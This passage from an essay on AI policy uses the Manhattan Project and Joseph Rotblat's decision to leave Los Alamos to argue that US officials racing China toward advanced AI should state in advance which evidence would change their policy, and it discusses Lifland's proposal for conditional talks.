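The fear was reasonable at first, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and the Allies knew little about their work. But in 1942 Germany decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. Allied investigators who followed the troops into Strasbourg in November 1944 found papers showing that the Germans were far behind. Around the same time, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists at Los Alamos, told Rotblat that Germany had apparently abandoned its bomb project. Rotblat left in December. Nearly everyone else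 stayed, and the United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, and some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. The second reason may have been a good one, but it was not why the project had started, so it needed a separate defence. The project also helped a different rival, because spies passed key information to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 more likely, so governments can also underestimate a rival.

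Rotblat could change his mind because he had joined for a specific reason and could recognise when it no longer applied. The Allies had also sent people to find out what the Germans were doing, though more than two years after the German decision. The equivalent for the race with China would be to say in advance which findings would change American policy. These might include how much computing power China devotes to its largest training runs, whether its government is funding a superintelligence project, and how it answers a concrete offer to slow down. An official who would recommend the same speed whether China was three months or three years behind is not basing that advice on the claim that China is close.

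Lifland's proposal includes a condition of this kind. The United States would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. American officials would still have to decide what evidence of that determination to accept, preferably before the talks began, because afterwards the companies waiting to resume would have a strong interest in finding such evidence.
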